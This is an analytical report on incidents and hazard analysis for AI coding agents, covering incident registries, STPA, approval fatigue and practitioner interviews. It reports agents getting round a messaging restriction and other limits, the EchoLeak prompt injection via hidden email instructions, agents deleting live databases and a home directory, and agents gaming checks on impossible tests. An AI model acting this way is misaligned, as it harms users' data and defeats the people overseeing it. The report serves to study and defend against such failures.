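The harm rates in these data can't be used to judge how well approval prompts work. Among records in which a generative system acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those where the agent needed approval and in 54% of those where it was fully autonomous. But 23 of the 25 approval records are research demonstrations or responsible disclosures, which almost never involve real harm. The other two are an attack and a failure without an attacker, and both caused harm. The 8% figure therefore reflects how researchers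 find flaws in products with approval prompts.

The share of generative-agent records with real harm also depends on the choice of sources. It is 24% with all sources included, 31% without the security research site that supplies the most records, and 40% without the ten largest sources.

Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which gives them a commercial interest in which cases they collect and how they label them. They plan a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not yet running when they froze the data. They do say outright that the registry cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail or how well controls work. It is useful for finding documented examples of a given failure, since one good example shows that the failure can happen.

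### Sixty-two incidents and the first-layer rule

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) tried to assign incidents to layers. They screened 363 candidate incidents and kept 62, of which 35 came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The others came mainly from company post-mortems and researchers' disclosures. They excluded robots and vehicles but accepted attacks that researchers had demonstrated against products in use, so their set includes cases without real harm. Prompt injection is prominent among the causes.

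CASE has four layers, each with its own theory of control. The table's last column matches the controls that Telukunta and colleagues list under each CASE layer to the five layers of a coding-agent system.

| CASE layer | Main cause | Involved at all | Typical controls | Nearest of the five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52 (84%) | 85% | Guardrails, limits on repeated attempts, narrow credentials | Model, harness and execution environment |
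| Groups of agents | 7 (11%) | 27% | Rules for shared memory, isolation between groups | Harness and execution environment, where agents share them |
| Human oversight | 2 (3%) | 69% | Approval gates, escalation, authority to override | Organisation, with approval requests in the harness |
| Operations | 1 (2%) | 79% | Release checks, gradual rollout, monitoring | CI pipeline and organisation |

The single-agent layer, which accounts for 84% of incidents, includes credentials and tool permissions as well as the model's own behaviour, so the figure doesn't show that the model is usually to blame. A company couldn't tell from it whether to change the model, add a harness rule or restrict a database account. The boundaries between layers are also loose. CASE puts narrow credentials under the single agent but puts separate identities for each agent, with their own tool permissions, under operations.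 An incident involving a shared token with excessive permissions could reasonably go in either layer.

The coding rule affects the results even more. When several layers contributed to an incident, Telukunta and colleagues assign it to the earliest layer that would have interrupted it if that layer had worked correctly, and record the others as secondary codes. A well-designed single agent, with suitable guardrails and minimal permissions, could have prevented most incidents, so most are assigned to the first layer. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that their rule skews the results toward that layer.

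#### The same incident under two rules

Suppose the online shop asks its agent to clear out old test records. The agent finds a key with full rights to the live database and proposes a deletion there. The harness asks for approval from a developer, who has already approved sixty requests that day and approves this one too. The database deletes the customer table. The shop then discovers that its nightly backup stopped working a month ago and that nobody was monitoring it.

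Under the CASE rule, this is a single-agent failure, because a key with narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion. Human oversight and operations are secondary codes. If the rule instead picked the last layer that could have prevented the permanent loss, the incident would be an operations failure, because someone monitoring the backups could have repaired them in time. Changing the rule shifts attention from credentials to backups, but the shop needs to fix both, as well as the approval process.

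The published secondary codes allow a rough version of this exercise for all 62 incidents. If each incident were assigned to the last layer on the CASE list that contributed to it, operations would account for 49 incidents (79%), and the single-agent share would fall from 84% to at most 15%. This recount isn't quite fair, since a layer can contribute to an incident without having been able to stop it, but it shows that the ranking of layers depends more on the assignment rule than on the incidents.

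The secondary codes are therefore more interesting. Of the 62 incidents, 51 (82%) have at least one. Of the 52 incidents assigned to the single agent, 36 also involved human oversight and 43 also involved operations. Telukunta and colleagues report that they had predicted many more incidents with groups of agents or human oversight as the main cause, and that this prediction failed. They base their case on the overlap between layers.

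#### How well the coders agreed

For the initial coding, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 extracted features from each source twice, using two differently worded prompts, and fixed rules then assigned layers based on those features. Agreement between the two passes was 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the wording of the prompt made little difference, but a model is likely to repeat its own mistakes in both passes.

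A comparison with GPT-5.6, a model from another company, gave a lower kappa of 0.643. The two models disagreed on 32 of the 363 candidates, mostly about whether the system was autonomous enough to include. The first author settled the disagreements, and the collection grew from 50 incidents to 62. Because the study excluded most candidates, these kappas largely measure agreement on what to exclude.

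Agreement on secondary codes was much worse. On average, the two models shared only about 17% of the secondary layers that either had assigned (an overlap of 0.173). The 82% figure and the recount above both depend on these codes. Two coders can agree that a second layer contributed without agreeing on which one, so the general claim that incidents involve several layers may be more reliable than the percentages for particular layers.

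#### What companies can buy

Telukunta and colleagues also read the documentation of 22 tools for building and running agents. Four of the six guardrail products fully covered at least one kind of single-agent control, but none fully covered human oversight or operations. Eight of the nine monitoring products covered operations, but only one of them fully covered oversight, while all seven products for coordinating agents did. A company that buys a guardrail and a monitoring tool will therefore probably have to build most of its oversight itself. The study may have missed features that vendors had not documented.

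### What an investigation has to record

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) have both counted incidents and investigated one closely. Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, first analysed 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found seven losses and fourteen hazards. The most common losses were injury and property damage. They concluded that the losses and hazards were not specific to AI, although the unsafe control actions and scenarios behind them might be. A count of hazards therefore gives little guidance on where to put a control.

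They then applied CAST to a health system that used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm automatically enrolled patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to a doctor. Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm had learned to predict future costs from insurance claims, and some groups use fewer medical services than they need, so their costs understate how ill they are.

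Someone who could record only one cause for this incident would probably blame the algorithm. Walsh and Schulker followed five steps: they assembled the facts, drew the control structure, examined each component's part in the loss, looked for flaws in the structure as a whole, and recommended improvements. The engineers had used cost to stand in for medical need, partly because they lacked a better measure. Administrators had approved a model whose workings they could not inspect. Neither group received feedback on how the model performed in use. Doctors trusted the scores and showed a similar bias in their own decisions. Giving doctors the final say would therefore help only if they did not share the algorithm's bias, which is the common-cause problem again.

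The case has nothing to do with coding agents, but an investigator could apply the same steps to one. The difficulty would be getting the evidence. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator needs to test competing explanations. They divide causes into three groups:

- system factors, such as training data, standing instructions and the code around the model
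- contextual factors, such as an unclear task, excessive access to tools or hostile text on a web page
- cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks something, misinterprets it, chooses badly or carries out a sound choice incorrectly

The third group describes faults visible in an agent's behaviour and does not assume that it thinks like a person.

The table arranges the evidence by layer. It combines the records Ezell and colleagues list with the questions Walsh and Schulker asked about people. Neither source directly covers the CI pipeline, so that row extends their approach.

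| Layer | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and settings, all inputs, reasoning traces, outputs |
| Harness | Inputs and outputs of each component, including filters; a log of changes to the code |
| Execution environment | Which tools the agent used, how it gained access, and the state of each tool before, during and after |
| CI pipeline | Which checks ran, their results, and who could edit them |
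| Organisation | Who was responsible, what information they had, and why their decision seemed reasonable |

The cause of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is unclear without these records. A researcher's email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public advisories describe the flaw and say that Microsoft fixed it, but they do not show whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or recognised them as separate and complied anyway. To find out, Ezell and colleagues say, an investigator would need the activity logs, the reasoning traces and the change log for Copilot's defences. The reasoning traces can mislead, because they do not always reflect how a model arrived at its output.

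Much of this material is private, so Ezell and colleagues recommend including redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators complete ones on request. Investigators can get complete logs only if they still exist. In 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing. Anthropic took about seven months to find the fourth of its cybersecurity evaluation incidents, so a 30-day limit on those transcripts would have destroyed the evidence. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for high-risk uses, even before anyone reports a problem.

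People also need a reason to report incidents. At a May 2026 workshop held by the US standards agency NIST, Violet Turri of the SEI called for a mandatory, federally overseen repository of first-hand reports, a channel for anonymous reports, and a register of AI systems set up before incidents occur (*Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri, 2026). If the repository also collected near misses, as aviation does, researchers would have some cases in which a control worked. They would still need to know how often agents ran in order to calculate a rate.

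### What builders of coding agents report

Incident reports don't mention safeguards that nobody installed, but people who build coding agents can describe them. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 practitioners from 12 organisations between February and May 2026. Fifteen of them worked at large technology companies. The researchers then surveyed a wider group and kept 80 of 89 responses, excluding people who gave too little evidence of having built such an agent. They recruited 55 of the 80 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

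Some interviewees said their teams were reluctant to add safeguards that might reduce performance, even when they knew the risk. One described the attitude as "we run with our eyes closed" and said the team dealt with problems as they came up. Another reported that an agent in a live system had spent nearly an hour getting round a restriction on messaging many people at once. In a third account, an agent started several thousand sub-agents, which deleted a user's home directory after their instructions dropped out of their overfull contexts. These stories are second-hand and have few details, but the last one fits the experiments on compaction, in which agents broke rules that had disappeared from a summary.

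Lyu and colleagues recommend enforcing high-risk constraints below the prompt, and 80.8% of survey respondents rated this practice as effective on a five-point scale from "very ineffective" to "essential". The figure measures opinion, not how many teams enforce constraints this way or how many failures doing so prevents. It cannot be a share of all 80 respondents, since no whole number of people out of 80 gives that percentage, so it probably leaves out those who answered "I don't know".

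The recommendation also combines intercepting tool calls, limiting access, sandboxing and asking a person for authorisation, which are controls that belong to the harness, the execution environment and the organisation. The survey therefore supports the view that a prompt alone is not enough, but it does not show which of these controls builders prefer. Respondents rated two other practices slightly higher, including having the agent stop and ask a person when it lacks necessary knowledge (83.5%).

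The interviews also help explain how safeguards decay. Participants said an update by the model's provider could change an agent's behaviour even when their team had changed nothing. FRAM had identified the same mismatch when a company replaces its model, but a team may not choose when its provider makes an update. Human review was also under strain. One interviewee said a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. Eight interviewees read the draft findings and agreed with them, which supports the researchers' interpretation but does not show that each story is accurate.

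### How people answer permission requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in the company's coding agent. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in a hundred were dangerous.

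A test with known dangerous commands is more informative. According to the blog Hyrax, which summarised Anthropic's data, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier caught 937 (89%). The commands were disguised, so people would presumably do better with obvious ones. But the testers missed about 86%, far more than the 10% assumed for each layer in the earlier example of three independent layers. Replacing one of those layers with a human approver with this miss rate raises the joint miss rate from 0.1% to almost 0.9%.

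The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from roughly 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is good evidence of fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the problem, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Fewer requests would help, but requests also need to be easier to judge.

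Anthropic published these results to justify making its automatic mode, which uses the classifier, the default for many customers. It also reported serious unintended harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automatic mode. If users chose the mode themselves, differences between the users or their tasks could explain some of that gap. The comparison on the same 1,053 commands avoids this problem, although Anthropic chose the commands.

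#### Why people approve without checking

Knowing about the risks does not seem to make developers more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, found that 70% of those aware of an incident or worrying practice often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported neither. People who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, so awareness may not be the cause. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of seven types of action.

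Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review. A company therefore can't assume that developers who review code carefully will also review agents' actions carefully before approving them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not give the user enough information to judge it. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Neither an approver nor a harness rule can tell what the script will do from the command's text alone.

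Frequent approval may also be mistaken for trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A harness that treats past approvals as a preference and widens the agent's permissions could therefore be relying on approvals from people who were no longer paying attention. The study adds that an agent's attempt at another route after a refusal is useful if the person objected only to the method, but can feel like overreach if they objected to the action's purpose.

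#### Fewer requests and better ones

Letting commands run freely inside a sandbox can reduce the number of requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this cut requests in Claude Code by 84%. In the earlier example of ten agents producing 200 requests a day, that would leave 32, or sixteen minutes of work instead of an hour and forty. The saving depends on a correctly configured sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes sandboxes as high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Part of the work therefore moves from the person who answers requests to the person who maintains the sandbox.

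Experienced users seem to be changing how they supervise agents. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a company study in which these users approved fewer steps but interrupted the agent more often. Interruption can correct an agent that is slowly going wrong, but it would have been too slow to save the PocketOS database.

People appear to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of its individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans are probably turned down over design or taste rather than safety. Still, a plan comes before the work starts and explains its purpose, which a single command often does not. A developer who reads "clear out old test records" can ask which database the agent will use and give it a key to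 only that database.

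## How well the hazard analyses match the failures

The two tables below are a rough check of how well hazard analysis predicts failures. They compare each of the six failures described earlier with the eight hazards that Carlucci and colleagues derived for a coding agent inside an AI company. "No" means that the public record contains no sign of the hazard, though it may still have been present.

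| Hazard | Replit | PocketOS | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1: more permissions than the task requires | Clear: could change live data during a freeze | Clear: a token for domains could delete volumes | Clear: Amazon itself blames a misconfigured role |
| H-2: output accepted without an independent check | Partial: nobody checked the command | Partial: nobody checked the command | Partial: engineers reportedly let the agent act alone |
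| H-3: only software filters what people see | Partial: the owner depended on the agent's reports | No: no monitoring to filter | No: nothing published on monitoring |
| H-4: safeguards too weak for the model | Partial: the freeze was only an instruction | Partial: in practice, only instructions stood in the way | Partial: peer review came afterwards |
| H-5: task beyond the validated range | No: no validated range published | No: a routine task | No: no validated range published |
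| H-6: agent faster than its overseers | Partial: the owner found out afterwards | Clear: the deletion took nine seconds | No: no timings published |
| H-7: agent influences its own evaluation | No: no evaluation involved | No: no evaluation involved | No: no evaluation involved |
| H-8: no safe rollback or shutdown | No: a rollback worked | Clear: the backups became unavailable with the volume | No: nothing published on the recovery |

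| Hazard | Amazon Q | Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations | Anthropic's October cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1 | Partial: the build service, not the assistant, had the excess rights | Clear: open internet in a test meant to have none | Partial: browsing tools could also submit forms |
| H-2 | Partial: unchecked code shipped, but an attacker wrote it | No: no output entered the company's code | Partial: a false tip went out unchecked, but to an outside body |
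| H-3 | No: no monitoring involved | No: the first search missed transcripts, but not through filtering | No: nothing published on filtering |
| H-4 | No: the model played no part | Clear: cyber safeguards were off while the network was open | Clear: a limit on web requests covered only some of them |
| H-5 | No: the model played no part | No: hacking was the planned test | Partial: alignment training was not yet sufficient for web tasks |
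| H-6 | No: the agent's speed played no part | Clear: one incident went unnoticed for about seven months | Partial: nobody stepped in, but few timings are public |
| H-7 | No: an attacker changed the code | No: the model did not alter the test | No: no sign of it |
| H-8 | Partial: AWS could not recall installed copies | No: no rollback problem reported | No: no rollback problem reported |

Of the 48 pairs of hazard and failure, nine match clearly, 15 match partly and 24 do not match. Excess permissions match all six failures at least partly. Action faster than intervention clearly matches two failures, and a dependency that prevents rollback clearly matches one. H-7 matches none of the six, although agents in the experiments on impossible tests did game the checks on their own work.

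### What the boundary left out

Amazon Q is the only failure without a clear match, partly because the analysis covers only loss of control. The analysis's verification constraint also applies only to AI-generated output, so a company could satisfy it and still ship code that a human attacker had planted. Applying the constraint to all code would close this gap.

Outside providers are a harder problem. The analysis draws its boundary around one AI developer, but at PocketOS the hosting company, Railway, had the last chance to stop the deletion. An analyst at PocketOS could have treated Railway as part of the environment and made the worst-case assumption STPA requires, which is that the host immediately carries out any request with a valid token. That assumption leads fairly directly to keeping a copy of the data somewhere else. Alternatively, the analyst could widen the boundary. Mylius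 suggests that an STPA could include computing and network providers, regulators and incident-reporting bodies, since they may be able to affect the outcome. But nobody has authority over all of them, so somebody would have to negotiate many of the resulting constraints.

The analysis also fits small firms poorly. It assigns five of its 22 unsafe control actions to a safety and security team. PocketOS's founder, by his own account, created the token, discovered the damage and spent the day helping customers. In a firm without a safety team, "oversight does not shut down the agent" is the normal situation, and the analysis does not indicate who should do that team's job.

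### Predictions that one incident cannot test

These failures provide less evidence about slow drift than about the other predictions, because an incident shows the state of the safeguards on one day, while drift would be a change over months. The PocketOS token, for example, could delete volumes from the day its owner created it, so its excess permission didn't result from drift. Evidence of drift would have to come from the figures over time that Carlucci and colleagues want auditors to see.

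Other predictions require different evidence. To test whether replacing a model leaves the monitors poorly matched to it, a company would have to compare the monitors' miss rates before and after the change. If agent-written code gradually became the standard for judging later code, the change would show up in a project's history, but probably not in an incident report. The lack of matching incidents is therefore very weak evidence against these predictions, especially since sudden losses get more publicity than gradual ones.

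### The hindsight objection

Even the clear matches are weak evidence for the analyses, because hazards this broad fit almost any accident once it has happened. If an agent has done damage, its safeguards were too weak (H-4), and it probably had some permission it did not need (H-1). Suppose H-4 would fit nine accidents in ten, whatever their cause. Even an analysis that always predicted correctly would then match only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, times as often as a useless one.

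The evidence is weaker still because Carlucci and colleagues published their analysis in June 2026, after the failures at Replit, PocketOS and Amazon. They also worked from public documents that described models getting round restrictions. Only Anthropic's two sets of cases became public after the analysis, so these are the only cases they predicted in the ordinary sense.

A stricter test is whether the analysis identified the controller that could have stopped the event, the feedback that controller lacked, and the constraint that would have prevented the loss. The next table applies this test to the STPA's unsafe control actions, loss scenarios and constraints.

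| Failure | Controller | Missing feedback | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Partly: an agent that writes code after a stop order, but not one that runs commands | Does not apply: the agent had the order | Yes: minimum permissions throughout the task |
| PocketOS | Engineer yes, hosting provider no | Yes: permissions that the engineer's usual view does not show | Yes: minimum permissions |
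| Kiro | Yes: an engineer who leaves permissions too wide | Unknown: the internal report is private | Yes: minimum permissions |
| Amazon Q | No: the release pipeline is not a controller | No | No: covers only AI-generated output |
| Cybersecurity evaluations | No: an outside partner built the tests | No: nothing about checking that a sandbox is closed | Partly: minimum permissions, without mentioning the network |
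| October cases | No: web forms are not among the agent's actions | No | Partly: minimum permissions, in general terms |

The analysis matches the PocketOS failure best. In one loss scenario, an engineer leaves excess permissions in place because the relevant information exists but does not appear in the normal view, which is close to what the founder said about the token. The match is worst for Amazon Q and the two sets of cases that became public after June. The separate STECA work came closer on the evaluations, because its description of a typical company includes misconfigured sandboxes as a known risk and its findings include that nobody is named as the author of sandbox policy.

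The test also shows that a useful scenario is misplaced. Carlucci and colleagues describe an agent that finds a way around a restriction, which resembles some of the October cases. Their table links this scenario to an engineer wrongly changing permissions and to an agent failing to run necessary commands, but not to an agent running commands beyond its task, where a reader would look for it.

Future analysts could make the test fairer by publishing a dated list of predictions and having other people match them to later incidents. The list could include decoy hazards from an unrelated industry. If the decoys matched as often as the real hazards, the matches would not be evidence that the analysis had predicted the incidents.

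Entropic Thoughts' *AWS DynamoDB Outage Analysis* shows how specific an STPA can be, even when done from outside the company. It is based on Amazon's public summary of a large outage. One program made plans for directing traffic to a database service, and several copies of another program carried them out. A delayed copy activated an old plan, which a second copy then deleted as out of date, leaving the service without an address.

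The author applied STPA's steps as mechanically as possible, listed "delete a plan while it is active" as an unsafe control action, and found that the planning program received no feedback on whether its plans had taken effect. This analysis comes much closer to passing the stricter test, since it identifies a controller and a constraint that would have prevented the outage. The author estimates the work would take about two hours, but already knew which components had contributed to the outage and modelled only those. An engineer working before the outage would have had to search a much larger system.

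### Google's pilot and later analyses

In Google's pilot of STPA on software, two engineers worked part-time for five months on service reliability. According to Mylius, they found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for the time spent, but the judgement was made in hindsight, and no second team spent the same time on an ordinary design review for comparison.

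*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a 2021 outage. A program automatically reduced the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. It received wrong figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The system held the change for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it notified nobody, and the reduction then caused a significant outage. The engineers had paid close attention to how the program calculated quotas, but much less to the figures it used. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that STPA often finds this imbalance.

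Railway's new 48-hour delay could fail in the same way. A customer would soon notice that a busy production database was gone, but might not notice a missing archive before the 48 hours are up.

The most convincing example concerns road closures on Google Maps. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a system that compared each new list of closures with the previous one and sent Maps only the differences. If an instruction to close a street got lost, the next comparison would show no difference, so the system would never resend it. This would happen even with every component working as designed. The team found the flaw with STPA and fixed it before it caused an incident. Anyone who reads the design can confirm the flaw without guessing what would have happened.

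The road closure analysis took 26 engineer-hours, and Klein and colleagues estimated that a later fix would take months. In *STPA for Program Management* (2025), three people each spent about an hour a week for four months, roughly 50 hours in total, analysing a programme that curates training material about generative AI. They described the result as accurate but not exhaustive. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report hundreds of scenarios from analyses that each took engineer-weeks. The people who promote the method at Google wrote most of these accounts, and they do not report how many scenarios were false alarms or how many later outages the analyses missed.

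### Comparisons with older methods

The usual alternatives are two older methods, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. FMEA lists the ways each component can fail and the effects of each failure. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works down through the combinations of causes that could produce it.

At PocketOS, an FMEA of Railway's server might well have missed the danger, because the server did what its designers intended. A fault tree could have included it, with "the agent sends a deletion" and "the token permits it" as joint causes of the loss. But the analyst would have had to think of both causes, and the second was already certain. Thomas (2012) argues in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* that fault trees overlook flawed requirements and poor interactions between components.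 Carlucci and colleagues set aside both FMEA and fault trees for similar reasons.

These arguments rest on what the methods are designed to find, not on measurements of what analysts find with them. Mylius, who favours STPA, accepts that other systematic methods might identify the same causes. The best comparison is still the one between STPA and HAZOP at the fertiliser plant described earlier. A fair trial for coding agents would give equally experienced teams the same design documents and number of hours, then count the real flaws and false alarms each team reported.

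### Whether two analysts would agree

Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to reach different results. Mylius's earlier analysis is a rough comparison because it also covers an AI agent inside an AI company, although it concentrates on stolen code. Mylius lists 18 hazards and at least 24 control actions, while Carlucci and colleagues list eight hazards and seven control actions. Yet both identify a shutdown that comes too late and trace it partly to organisational pressure or procedure. This overlap is encouraging, but the analyses are not independent, because Carlucci and colleagues cite the earlier one and thank Mylius for comments.

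Training experience suggests that much of the variation starts with the diagram. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, reports that choosing a useful level of abstraction was a major difficulty in a two-day workshop. A typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, but one with only four revealed missing feedback. Most people who attended a later three-day workshop did not try STPA on their own systems afterward. A small firm that buys a course may therefore still need an experienced analyst.

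Every later step of the analysis depends on which boxes the analyst draws. If one analyst draws the hosting provider as a controller and another leaves it out, only the first will ask what happens when the provider deletes data too early. Two teams could catch such differences with little effort by comparing their diagrams before they continue.

### Analyses drafted by language models

Language models can produce the long lists that STPA requires, and researchers have tested them on this task since at least 2023. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to analyse an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand, then compared the results with published analyses by human experts. ChatGPT was inadequate on its own, but repeated exchanges with experts could produce better results than the experts' own. Prompts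 written specifically for STPA made the answers more relevant but less comprehensive. Models have improved greatly since then, so the finding about ChatGPT alone is mainly of historical interest.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* tests a more recent tool with models from five vendors. The tool creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill it in or explain why it does not apply. This prevents gaps like the one in Carlucci and colleagues' analysis, which has no timing entry for shell commands. The tool cannot help when a controller is missing from the diagram, because it creates no entries for that controller.

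The tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Agreement between models was hard to measure. An early version counted two models as disagreeing completely when they used different names for the same controller. Matching by shared words fixed that, but it still gave agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than matching by meaning. Any study of agreement between human analysts would face the same problem. The paper also reports that an early jump to full coverage of the hazards specific to AI tools disappeared when the researchers repeated the test under controlled settings.

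None of this shows how many real flaws a model would find. Published incidents make a poor test, because a model trained on news about PocketOS may repeat what it learned in training. Unpublished incidents from a company's own records would be better, provided the model received only design documents from before the failure.

### Requirements and certificates

Even a thorough hazard analysis can do harm if people assume that completing it makes a system safe. In "Unsafe at any AUC", Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations may carry out risk management as an end in itself, without reducing risk. In their example, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The new aircraft differed in key ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and fatal accidents followed. An AI company that reused a hazard analysis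 from an earlier agent could make a similar mistake, although Mylius reasonably points out that reuse would lower the cost.

The usual reply is that STPA produces requirements, and writing a requirement doesn't ensure that the system meets it. In Google's quota example, the analysis produces the rule that the program must not reduce a service's quota below what the service currently needs. Somebody still has to build that rule into the system and check that it works.

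This reply is right about the method but does not fully answer the warning, because requirements can become part of a certificate. Mylius describes how to build a safety case from an STPA. The top-level claim, that a system is safe to deploy in a given context, is broken down into losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, with safeguards as the supporting evidence. The argument holds only if each list is complete, and the missing hosting provider shows how easily an item can be left out.

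A company can reduce the danger by recording, for each requirement, who enforces it and when somebody last tested it. A suitable test of the PocketOS constraint would be to create a disposable volume in production, try to delete it with the agent's credentials, and confirm that the server rejects the request.
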